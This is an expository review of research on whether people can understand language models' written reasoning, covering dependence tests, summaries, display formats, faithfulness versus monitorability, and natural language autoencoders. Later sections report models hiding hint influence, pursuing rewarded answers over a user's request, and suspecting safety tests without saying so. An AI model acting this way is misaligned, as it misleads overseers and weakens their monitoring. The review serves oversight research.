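Even if a model depends on its written steps, a reader may not see which steps it depends on. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this directly. They treat each sentence as a step, and say that step t depends on an earlier step c if removing c alone makes the model write something different in meaning at t:

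c → t if and only if M(q, all steps before t) ≉ M(q, all steps before t except c)

Here q is the question, M is the next sentence the model writes, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". At least one step must come between c and t, because if c were the last sentence before the cut, the model would write c again. The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling could not cause a change.

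A second language model rated how similar each regenerated sentence was to the original on a ten-point scale. Levy and colleagues counted a rating of 2 or below as a change and 8 or above as no change, and left out the borderline cases. They checked a sample of 200 sentences by hand and agreed with the ratings every time.

One question concerns James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. How many metres is that per week? The model's reasoning begins like this:

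| Step | Content | Option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notes that James is doing sprints | A |
| 2 | Restates the problem, including the 60 metres | B |
| 3 | States the aim of finding the weekly total | – |
| 4 | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" | C |
| 5 | Proposes to look at the components of the problem | D |
| 6 | Works out that there are three sprints in each of three sessions | – |
| Target | "Each sprint is 60 meters" | – |

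Participants had to choose which of the four marked steps the target depended on. They were also shown that, without that step, the target would begin "So first, maybe I should find". The correct answer is C, the remark about breaking the problem down. When it was removed, the model's output switched from listing facts to planning. B is the more obvious choice because it contains the 60 metres, but when the researchers removed it, the model still wrote an equivalent sentence, presumably because the question gives the length of a sprint.

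The 80 participants had at least a bachelor's degree and spoke English as their first language. Each answered 50 questions, with bonuses for high scores. The questions came from 30 reasoning texts that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had written for 15 school arithmetic problems. Both models had solved every problem correctly.

On average, participants chose the right step 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Technical background, education, frequency of AI use and time spent on a question made no significant difference. Participants scored 37.8% on the DeepSeek texts but 20.9% on the Qwen texts, worse than guessing.

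Agreement between readers was not a reliable guide either. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same step. The version of 28 August 2025 still gives two figures for how often these majority choices were right, 42% in the abstract and 40% in the results section. Only 40% fits 25 questions, because 10 correct answers would be 40% and 11 would be 44%. Someone guessing would get at least 10 of the 25 right about 7% of the time.

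### What counts as a dependence

The result depends on an unusual definition of what matters. A test that removes one sentence at a time can miss the model's use of information that appears more than once. In the sprint problem, the model may well have used the 60 metres when it wrote the target, but the test would not detect this if another copy remained. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports a similar difficulty. Its interventions on single steps gave negative results, which the researchers attribute to the model's ability to recover the correct answer from its other steps.

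Redundancy can't explain every answer that surprised people. In another problem, Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which has 20, and the target sentence multiplies the two numbers. Most participants chose the sentence containing "four times", but removing it made no difference because the model had repeated that fact just before the target. The correct choice was "Seattle has 20 sheep". Removing that sentence changed the target, even though the same fact also appeared in the question and in another step.

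Without it, the model wrote that it could work out the number of sheep in Charleston and then in Toulouse. The wording was different, but the model quite possibly took the same route to the same total. The test detects any change in what the model writes next, including a change in order, whereas a reader looking for a cause will naturally look for a logical premise.

The starkest example is a problem about buying 16 glasses. After reaching a total of $64, the model wrote "Wait, is that right?" This question depended on the opening words, "Okay, let's see", because without them the model went straight to its conclusion. Most participants thought it depended on an earlier calculation of the discount. Perhaps a casual opening makes a model more likely to question its answer later. But the model always picked the most probable token, so if the question and the conclusion were almost equally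 likely, a small change in probability could also have switched the output. Under this test, a drop in the question's probability from 51% to 49% counts as a dependence, but a drop from 99% to 60% does not.

Levy and colleagues regard such cases as evidence that models use language effectively but by very different rules from people. This is partly fair, since a reader who constructs a story about how one sentence led to the next will often be wrong about what the model would have written otherwise. But the study never measured the effect of a step on the final answer, so it doesn't show that the reader is wrong about why the answer is $64.

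The study also did not test whether people can judge an answer, because every answer in it was correct and participants had no errors to find. A reader who sees "16 × 5 = 90" can reject the conclusion without knowing which earlier sentence prompted the multiplication. Fok and Weld consider this kind of check useful, and how well people do it may depend on whether they read the full reasoning or a shorter form of it.

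### Steps that change the final answer

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure importance in a way that avoids some of these problems. They stop a model just before a step and have it finish the problem 50 times, then do the same just after the step. The step's importance, which they call its advantage, is

A = Q − V

where V is the share of the first set of attempts that reach the model's original final answer, and Q is the share of the second set. Because the measure averages over many attempts, a near tie between two sentences does not count as a large effect unless it also affects the answer.

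In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. Both sentences read like routine self-checking, but the first had no effect on the probability of reaching the final answer. The second led the model to find a wrong sign in those coordinates and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

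Such steps are rare. When Du and colleagues tested the small model Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems with its extended reasoning mode off, only 1.8% of steps changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points, and the share was even lower with the mode on. Responses to easy problems were also less likely to contain any such step. Levy and colleagues used arithmetic problems from one of the easier collections, where a model can often reach its answer regardless of the steps it writes.

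Even this measure doesn't capture everything people mean by importance. Suppose a model has to evaluate a long logical expression and would get it right from any point. Working out one part of the expression is logically necessary, but its advantage is zero because the model was certain to do it anyway. A reader can therefore be right to call the step essential even though a researcher using this measure would call it uninformative.

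Du and colleagues also used their measure to re-examine the hint test. They tested Qwen3-1.7B on 100 stories in which most people thought the author had behaved badly, with and without a hint that the author was not in the wrong. The share of responses containing at least one step that substantially changed the answer's probability fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it. The hint mostly determined the answer before the reasoning began, so even a text that mentioned the hint could consist of steps that made no difference to the answer.

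The researchers then asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone. The best untrained judge scored only about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training helped, but mainly with responses that ended in a wrong answer. Among the 0.5% of steps that the better trained judges ranked highest, 55–60% were important in incorrect responses and 8–16% in correct ones. Obvious mistakes may be easier to recognise than the steps that make a solution work. Another possible explanation, which Du and colleagues suggest, is that the important step in a wrong response is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to find. All the judges were language models, so the results don't show how well people would do.

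### Faithfulness and monitorability

If a reader can catch a wrong answer without knowing how the model produced it, then evidence that readers catch errors is not evidence that they understand the model's computation, or the reverse. Li and colleagues make this argument for any observer of a model's reasoning, whether a person or another model. To establish that the text is faithful to the computation, researchers have to show that the network's activations represent what a step says and that this representation helps produce the output. Monitorability is a relation between the text and an observer, so researchers have to show that a particular observer detects a particular property more accurately than a simple baseline, on cases not used to develop the method.

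A text may accurately reflect a model's calculation even when that calculation is too difficult for the reader to check. A model may also settle on an answer first and then write a justification that rests on an obviously false premise. A reader can still see that something is wrong, even though the justification played no part in producing the answer.

In the first of two case studies by Li and colleagues, three models analysed program code for security flaws. In one model, the researchers suppressed a direction in the activations associated with identifying a flaw. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random directions. This suggests that the written step corresponded to something in the computation, although the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.051).

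A panel of three language models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect, using the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. For the first model, the panel chose the right label 42% of the time, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%. Across all three models, it labelled 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. It often accepted a coherent explanation whose central technical claim was false. Two people with the same material agreed with each other moderately well, so the material had some value.

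The second case study uses the questions with the professor's hint. In all 22 cases, a language model correctly identified whether the hint had changed the answer. But seven attempts to locate the hint's effect at a particular place in the network failed, so these correct identifications did not show that anyone understood how the hint worked.

Both case studies are weaker than the argument they illustrate. In the first, the researchers chose test cases in a way that over-represented the panel's errors, and a panel drawn from three companies' models was better at separating correct analyses from the rest. In the second, a label-only baseline, which looked only at the final answer, also got all 22 cases right, because the changed answers always matched the hint and the unchanged ones never did. The reasoning text added nothing to this baseline, so the case can't show that an observer can learn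 something useful from an unfaithful text. Li and colleagues accept that they have not proved the two properties fully independent.

Davies and Bearman describe monitoring as a chain of five conditions: the model must need its reasoning text, the text must be readable, it must be faithful, an observer must detect harmful behaviour from it, and it must reveal more than the model's actions alone. On their account, an unfaithful text may mislead an observer who relies on it, however well the observer performs on a test. They also accept that an observer can miss what matters even when the text scores well on readability and faithfulness, so they want developers to report each condition separately.

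If an observer fails because the text is unfaithful, developers need to change how the model reasons. If the observer can't follow the subject, they need a better observer, since more faithful text won't help. The cause of failure may also change from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as less monitorable than its predecessor.

Li and colleagues expect that stronger models may make better observers and close the gap, but they argue that a better observer would establish monitorability only for itself and leave open whether the text is faithful. A better observer would also be harder to test. Once it judges reasoning better than people do, agreement with human labels no longer shows that it is right, so researchers need another way to establish the truth, such as running the code.

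## Summaries, plans and other short forms of model reasoning

Levy and colleagues could test readers on every sentence that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 wrote, because both are open models. Users of commercial models generally see only a summary of the reasoning, which another model may have written. The original reasoning may misrepresent how the model reached its answer, and a summary can introduce further omissions and mistakes.

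One reason to shorten a model's reasoning is its length. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* says that a model may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens before it responds. A reviewer with a queue of cases couldn't read that much for each one. The companies also have their own reasons for keeping the full text private.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show

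None of the three companies gives outside developers the raw reasoning of its hosted models. OpenAI provides a summary only if the developer requests one. Anthropic explains in *Thinking* that no setting returns the raw text and that a different model writes the summary. On its recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, developers get the summary only if they ask for it. Google also releases only summaries of what it calls Gemini's "raw thoughts", and developers have to turn them on. Whether a reviewer sees any reasoning therefore depends on the people who built the reviewing software.

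OpenAI cites safety as its reason for withholding the raw chain of thought in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. Anthropic says that summaries prevent misuse, but neither company elaborates there. By contrast, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how services that run its open-weight gpt-oss models can return the raw text.

The companies say little about what their summaries omit. Anthropic writes that summarising "preserves the key ideas". Google notes in its Japanese documentation, *Gemini の思考*, that some kinds of thought, such as images, may have no text summary. Google also advises developers to study the summary when a model gives an unexpected response, to see how it reached its conclusion, but this works only if the summary includes the step that went wrong.

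Two examples from the guides show how much summaries can differ in usefulness. Anthropic's example asks for the largest number that divides both 1,071 and 462. The summary gives the whole calculation:

1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
462 = 3 × 147 + 21
147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The answer is 21, and anyone who knows the method can check each line, which is what Fok and Weld ask of an explanation. OpenAI's example is a question about the capital of France. The summary describes the answer as a well-known fact and includes the idea of mentioning the city's history, art and culture, followed by a decision to keep the reply short. Although it reads like a train of thought, nothing in it would help a reader check the answer.

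### What shortening can lose

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that the full reasoning of Claude models was about five times as long as the displayed summary, and that one summary of a mathematical solution contained only remarks about formatting the answer. Because raw reasoning often repeats itself, a summary one-fifth as long could still keep every step that a reviewer needs. The summary about formatting is more worrying because it left out all the mathematics, but it is a single case.

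A more useful measure would be how often a summary omits something that would have changed the reviewer's judgement. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) comes close by comparing open models' reasoning text with their final answers after the models received misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning text acknowledged a hint's influence, the answer did not. The share was above 90% for two of the models, although cut-off answers account for a small part of one of those figures.

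A final answer isn't meant to summarise the reasoning, so a real summary would probably do better than the answer. But a summariser can easily leave out the acknowledgement of a hint, because it may be one sentence among hundreds and contribute nothing to the argument for the answer.

Readers are also bad at noticing missing steps. In an experiment in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read flawed chains of reasoning. They overlooked the flaw and still relied heavily on the model in 27.5% of the trials with a missing step, compared with 14.5% of the trials with a contradiction. This may be because people fill in unstated premises themselves, as they do in conversation. The missing steps were flaws in the reasoning rather than omissions made in summarising it, but readers of a summary face the same difficulty because nothing marks where a step was left out.

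### Judging an answer from the full text or a summary

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether people judge answers better with the full text of a model's reasoning or with a summary. They recruited high-school graduates, who knew some science but would struggle to solve the problems. Each person judged eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. Each of the five groups, including a label-only baseline, had 25 people.

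| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusions that full reasoning persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers than the baseline group and no more wrong ones, and they did as well overall as people who saw both arguments. People who saw the summary accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the baseline group.

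With about 200 judgements per group, even the largest gain over the answer alone, 6.6 points, could be due to chance. The summary's score falls between those of the answer and the full text, as expected if it kept some of the useful content, but this order didn't hold in every subgroup. Among people who thought they could solve a problem given more time, those with the full text were right more often than those with the summary (61.7% against 51.8%). Among people who said they already knew the answer, those with the summary did better (79.2% against 63.6%).

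### Six formats and planted errors

Developers can also tell a model to set out its reasoning in a particular form from the start. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six such formats. A simple problem from one of the paper's prompts shows how they differ: Elsa has 5 apples and Anna has 2 more than Elsa, so how many do they have together?

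- A direct answer gives 12, with little or no working.
- Plain step-by-step text works out that Anna has 5 + 2 = 7 apples, then that the two have 5 + 7 = 12.
- Self-consistency solves the problem several times, five in this study, and takes the most common answer.
- Plan-and-solve first states a plan, such as finding Anna's total and adding Elsa's, and then carries it out.
- Least-to-most splits the problem into smaller questions, starting with how many apples Anna has, and answers them in order.
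- Buffer of thoughts picks a general template for this type of problem and fills in the details.

GPT-5 wrote all the texts. OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning of its hosted models, so even the plain steps were part of GPT-5's visible response. The study therefore compares ways of presenting a solution and can't show how any of them compares with raw reasoning.

Each of the 50 participants worked on one type of problem: school arithmetic, logic puzzles, or HotPotQA questions, which require facts from several passages. They saw three problems, each in all six formats. For one problem they picked out the important steps, for another they looked for errors, and for the third they rated their trust in the reasoning. In the error task, the researchers had planted a mistake in some of the six texts, either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step.

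A false alarm meant flagging a text that had no planted error or answering "I cannot determine" about one. At the end, participants chose the format they found most helpful for evaluating AI outputs, and five saw no difference.

| Format | Chosen as most helpful | False alarms | Planted error located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) |
| Plain steps | 11 | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) |
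| Self-consistency | 0 | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) |
| Plan-and-solve | 13 | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) |
| Least-to-most | 11 | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) |
| Buffer of thoughts | 7 | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer more structured formats but check plain steps more accurately. The counts support only part of this. If plain steps and plan-and-solve were equally good, a gap in false alarms as large as 2 versus 5 would still arise about 40% of the time, but a gap as large as the one in locating errors would arise less than 1% of the time. However, least-to-most, which is also structured, did almost as well as plain steps at locating errors.

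The location figures also leave out readers who missed the error or couldn't say where it was. Counting them, readers located the error in 21 of 24 texts with plain steps (88%), 19 of 26 with least-to-most (73%) and 12 of 24 with plan-and-solve (50%).

In every format, readers noticed that something was wrong in 92–96% of the flawed texts. Plain steps had the lowest rate, at 22 of 24, but the difference is trivial. The format had much more effect on where people thought the error was than on whether they noticed one, so it matters mainly to reviewers who have to correct an answer rather than just accept or reject it.

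Plan-and-solve texts may have been harder because the same fact can appear in both the plan and the working, so a reader could reasonably blame a different step from the one the researchers had altered. None of the 12 readers who found the right step in a plan-and-solve text also chose the right type of error, compared with 10 of 21 for plain steps.

#### Agreement about the important steps

Levy and colleagues could mark readers' choices of important steps as right or wrong. Lim and colleagues had no correct answers to check against, so they measured how much readers agreed with one another, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

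Plain steps made a planted error easy to locate, but readers of the same texts disagreed considerably about which steps mattered. Agreement about which step led most directly to the answer was 0.30 for plain steps, 0.26 for plan-and-solve and 0.19 for least-to-most. Across all six formats, it ranged from 0.11 for buffer of thoughts to 0.37 for self-consistency. Agreement about which step supplied an important supporting fact, rule or check was 0.07 for plain steps, and ranged from 0.05 for least-to-most to 0.48 for direct answers.

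Participants also looked for a step where the reasoning changed its approach. They named one in 64% of responses for buffer of thoughts, 60% for plan-and-solve and 58% for plain steps. Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that planning formats make it easier to see how the reasoning is organised, but the gap between plan-and-solve and plain steps is only about one participant. The measure also counts any step a participant named, even though a short arithmetic solution may not change its approach at all.

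#### Students, short problems and artificial errors

The participants were students in courses taught by the study's principal investigator. The problems were short, averaging 3.8 steps. Of the 140 problems they tried, the researchers kept only the 27 that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats. That makes the formats easier to compare but removes the hard cases, where reviewers most need help.

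Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. The researchers changed one step in a sound solution, whereas a model's own mistaken assumption can affect its whole argument. Each participant also saw the same problem six times, sometimes with the error and sometimes without it, so a careful reader could have found the error by comparing versions.

The researchers planted errors in HotPotQA problems only for the least-to-most and buffer-of-thoughts formats, because they could change a fact cleanly only in those two. The location scores for the other four formats therefore come entirely from arithmetic and logic problems. This doesn't distort the comparison between plain steps and plan-and-solve, since neither had HotPotQA errors, but it makes comparisons with least-to-most less reliable.

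#### Did people prefer the wrong format?

Plan-and-solve won the overall vote by only two people. On more specific questions, participants' opinions matched their performance quite well. When Lim and colleagues asked which format made incorrect steps easiest to detect, plain steps got the most votes, with 16. When asked which format made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong, 13 participants chose least-to-most and 10 chose plain steps. Participants did locate errors best with those two formats.

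Lim and colleagues also warn that readers place high trust in the preferred formats and have little intention of checking them. On five-point scales, readers' willingness to rely on the reasoning averaged 4.04 for plain steps and 3.88 for plan-and-solve, and their willingness to use it without checking averaged 2.44 and 2.64. These differences are small. The texts in this task contained no planted errors, so the ratings can't show whether anyone's trust was misplaced.

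In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people caught fewer errors with the display they preferred. That result is stronger evidence of a conflict between preference and performance than a two-vote lead is.

### Timing, tone and editable trees

Lim and colleagues cite two other studies of how people use reasoning displays. Neither contradicts their results, but neither tests the same thing.

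In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people answers to fact-checking questions, each with a few sentences of reasoning. Half of the reasoning texts were flawed. In one example, the answer correctly stated that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but the reasoning began by placing Miami in California. Some people saw the reasoning at once, some after a delay, and some only if they clicked a button.

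The timing made no significant difference, although each group had only 22 or 23 people. People accepted the answer 94% of the time when the reasoning was sound and 86% of the time when it was flawed. In the Miami example, the answer was true in both versions, so people who accepted it despite the flaw were right to do so, and the harm was that the flaw led others to reject it. The 86% acceptance rate is therefore not clear evidence of overreliance.

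Tone mattered about as much as accuracy. Sun and colleagues ended some texts with a sentence expressing confidence and others with one expressing doubt. People accepted the answer 96% of the time after the confident ending and 84% after the doubtful one. A summariser that rewrites hesitant reasoning in a confident voice could therefore change people's decisions without changing the facts.

When Sun and colleagues asked what made reasoning helpful, participants said they wanted separate steps so they could see where an answer went wrong. Some also wanted a summary first and the full version on demand. The preference for separate steps fits Lim and colleagues' results for plain steps and least-to-most.

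*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces Hippo, a display that arranges a model's reasoning as a tree of topics. If someone asks where to go for spring break, one branch may cover beaches and divide into popular and quiet ones. The user can edit, add or delete branches, and the model then writes its response from the edited tree. Hippo also pauses to ask about the user's circumstances and can collapse a long branch into a summary.

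Participants in a 16-person study reported more control, better understanding and greater awareness of the model's assumptions with Hippo than with a simpler editable display. They also felt more confident in their final decisions. Like Lim and colleagues' participants, they welcomed structure. But Pang and colleagues designed Hippo for decisions that depend on personal values and trade-offs. Such decisions often have no correct answer, so the reported confidence doesn't show that people decided better.

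### Ratings of readability

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), the researchers asked whether the text that is most useful for training a model is also the easiest for people to read. They used questions about which events happened at the same time, and prepared four kinds of reasoning text:

- raw reasoning from DeepSeek-R1
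- summaries of that reasoning in under 100 words, written by the smaller model GPT-4o-mini
- explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote after seeing the reasoning and the answer
- short, correct derivations that a program produced by extracting the relevant facts from the passage

Bhambri and colleagues trained four small models on each kind of text. The raw R1 text gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, and the program's correct derivations were among the least useful.

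They then recruited 100 people, split them into four groups of 25, and showed each group only one kind of text. Each person rated five examples from 1 to 5. The published table calls the results medians, but figures such as 4.45 look more like averages.

| Rating | Raw R1 text | Summary | Later explanation | Program's derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the model's reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
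| No major gaps or missing steps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mentally demanding | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

People found the raw text the hardest to follow on every measure. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should let models reason in whatever way works best and produce explanations for people separately. That is sensible if the aim is to make answers easier to follow, but it would not give reviewers more insight into the model. An explanation can be clear without accurately describing how the model reached its answer.

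People rated how smoothly the text led to the answer, rather than how much insight it gave them. They scored the summaries much higher than the raw text for having no missing steps, although GPT-4o-mini had made the summaries by leaving things out. Nobody saw both versions, so they could not have known this. They also gave their highest scores for understanding the model's reasoning to derivations that a program had written. Measuring insight would have required something like a prediction test on slightly different questions.

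Small models learn well from R1's raw text, perhaps because its length gives them more steps to imitate. Their success doesn't show that the text accurately describes how R1 reached its answers.

Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each display had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the arguments for the answer, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the full reasoning texts. Although participants found the arguments most helpful, another model had written them after R1 answered, so they were not a record of R1's reasoning.

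When participants found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, those figures were 35.6% and 66.7%. Finding the reasoning helpful didn't necessarily cause the mistakes, because people may call reasoning helpful when they have already decided to accept the answer.

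## Written descriptions of a model's internal activations

Even a complete written account of a model's reasoning leaves out the calculation inside each run of the network. Several methods now try to describe that calculation in words, working from the network's activations, which are often lists of thousands of numbers. All of these methods are post hoc, so the model's output doesn't depend on the description.

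### Labelled features

A single number in an activation can respond to several unrelated things, so reading the list directly reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits an activation into parts called features. Each feature has a fixed direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the activation, and the autoencoder rebuilds the activation h as a weighted sum of directions:

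h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here d is a feature's direction and f is how strongly the feature is active. The method is called sparse because nearly all the f values are zero. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained autoencoders in which only 32 of about 32,000 features could be active at once. Training rewards reconstructing the activations accurately, whether or not people can understand the features, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

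A language model usually writes the label for a feature. It reads passages in which the feature is active and describes in a sentence what they have in common. For a feature that is active on "2000 kg of steel" and "10 tons of wheat", the label might be "units of measurement". To score the label, a second model reads it along with new passages and predicts which of them activate the feature. In *C²R* (2026), three people did the same task for 30 features, and the second model's predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time.

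A low score can mean that the feature responds to inputs with no pattern anyone could describe, or that the pattern is clear but the language model described it badly, perhaps because it saw too few examples. Paulo and Belrose object that the score depends on both the quality of the label and the quality of the feature. In their alternative test, people see five short passages with some words highlighted and no label. Four activate the feature, and people try to pick out the one that doesn't.

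On 105 features, people were right 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and under 30% on one in seven. The participants were the researchers themselves, but scores from the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 on the same features correlated closely with theirs (0.83). Many features therefore have a recognisable pattern, although the label a reviewer sees may describe it poorly if it is all they have.

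Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, repeat a warning from earlier work at OpenAI that a label may describe something that merely accompanies the feature's real trigger. Such a label can get a high score but stop predicting well when the texts change. The score also measures only how well a label predicts when a feature is active, and a feature with a perfectly accurate label can be active without affecting the model's answer.

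### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the fixed list of features with free text. Their method uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

1. The researchers take an activation h from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
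2. The first model, the verbalizer, receives h in the place where a word would normally go and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
3. The second model, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and computes an estimate of the activation, ĥ.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer when ĥ is close to h, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer.

The researchers report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

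FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that returned h̄ for every text would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This formula does not require readable English, and the verbalizer at first produced nonsense. The researchers therefore began by training both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer close to its earlier way of writing. The researchers accept that this introduces unknown biases. The descriptions sound like reports of thought partly because the verbalizer was first trained on Claude's guesses.

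The method has still led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, which they confirmed by finding examples where the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language.

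Evidence also suggests that descriptions contain information a model doesn't report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the model Qwen3-8B to identify a writer's native language or age group, or the period of a book. With almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when reading descriptions of its own activations than when reading the original text. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so the benefit may be smaller for more capable models.

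#### Why good reconstruction doesn't make each sentence true

The reconstruction score applies to the whole description, and a false sentence can raise the score. In one example, the text concerned Korean historical records, and the description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. The false claim still gave the reconstructor accurate information about the topic, Korean history.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from the descriptions to see how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. The verbalizer made false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved. Claims were more reliable when they described general themes rather than specific details, and when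 they recurred at several positions in the text. The researchers advise users to read for themes and to confirm what they find by other means.

Šekrst and Geld argue that the test itself is flawed, because a description can identify an activation well enough to reconstruct it without explaining what the activation does. Bazzani and Mossing mention an extreme case, in which the description repeats the passage given to the model. The reconstructor is built from the model's own earlier layers, so it could process the passage and produce nearly the same activation. The description would then get an excellent score, even though the reader would learn nothing from it. In practice, the descriptions are too short to copy a long passage in full, though they sometimes quote from it.

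The two models could also develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. This is good evidence against a code, but it does not show that the descriptions are true, because a false sentence about Korean history would also keep its meaning in translation.

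Readers can check a description's claims about the text against the text itself, but they can't check its claims about what the model was planning or believed in the same way. The researchers therefore tested some of these claims by editing them. In one test, Claude was completing a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, used the reconstructor to convert both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, Claude then wrote a line ending in "mouse" or "house".

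Adding "mouse" to an activation might make the model write "mouse" regardless of what the activation meant before. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions indicated that even numbers were rewarded, and the model nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and applied the resulting difference to the activation, the model gave odd numbers much more often. They take this as evidence that the description had captured a belief behind the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit may have worked like an extra instruction. In their view, the experiment shows that the activation affects the choice, but not whether it is a belief.

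The same disagreement arises over safety tests. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions suggested in more than 5% of transcripts that Claude suspected a test, and in 7 of those 10, Claude never wrote that it did. This share fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. But Šekrst and Geld point out that the same would happen if the activations only registered that a prompt looked artificial.

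#### Training for truth

Bazzani and Mossing used an AI judge to compare each description with the text, and training rewarded claims that were verifiably true and penalised those that were verifiably false. This made the checkable claims much more accurate. However, when the researchers applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, so they used it only in a short final stage.

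Better reconstruction can come with less useful descriptions. In one 500-step training run, every test score improved during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at naming the method behind a mathematical answer and at revealing a book's period. The version with the best reconstruction score was therefore not the best choice for those purposes.

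### A test on competition mathematics

In 2026, independent researchers tested whether such descriptions reveal how a model solves a problem. They gave about 900 school competition problems to three open-weight models, Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3, and required them to answer immediately without written working, so any intermediate steps had to take place inside the network. The researchers then examined the description of the activation just before each answer.

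Few descriptions contained a coherent line of reasoning, and they often included the model's answer among several other numbers, with nothing to single it out. Some looked impressive, such as the one produced when Gemma correctly answered that an octagon has 20 diagonals, which contained both the general formula for diagonals and the answer. But Gemma may have retrieved both from memory without using the formula to calculate the answer.

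The descriptions were least informative about mistakes, where a reviewer would need them most. Only about 3% of Gemma's 763 wrong answers came with at least an ambiguous sign of what had gone wrong, and only two came with a fairly clear one. One of the two was an answer to a problem that asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite (not prime). The correct answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The description referred to pseudoprimes, which are composite numbers that pass certain tests for primes, and 561 is a well-known example.

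When the researchers corrected that part of the description and applied the difference to Gemma's activation, Gemma gave the right answer. This does not confirm the diagnosis, because disturbing the activation in any way may have been enough. Across 65 promising problems, corrections of this kind fixed 11 answers, and a correction borrowed from a different problem fixed 10. Another language model also guessed the pseudoprime mistake from the problem and the wrong answer alone.

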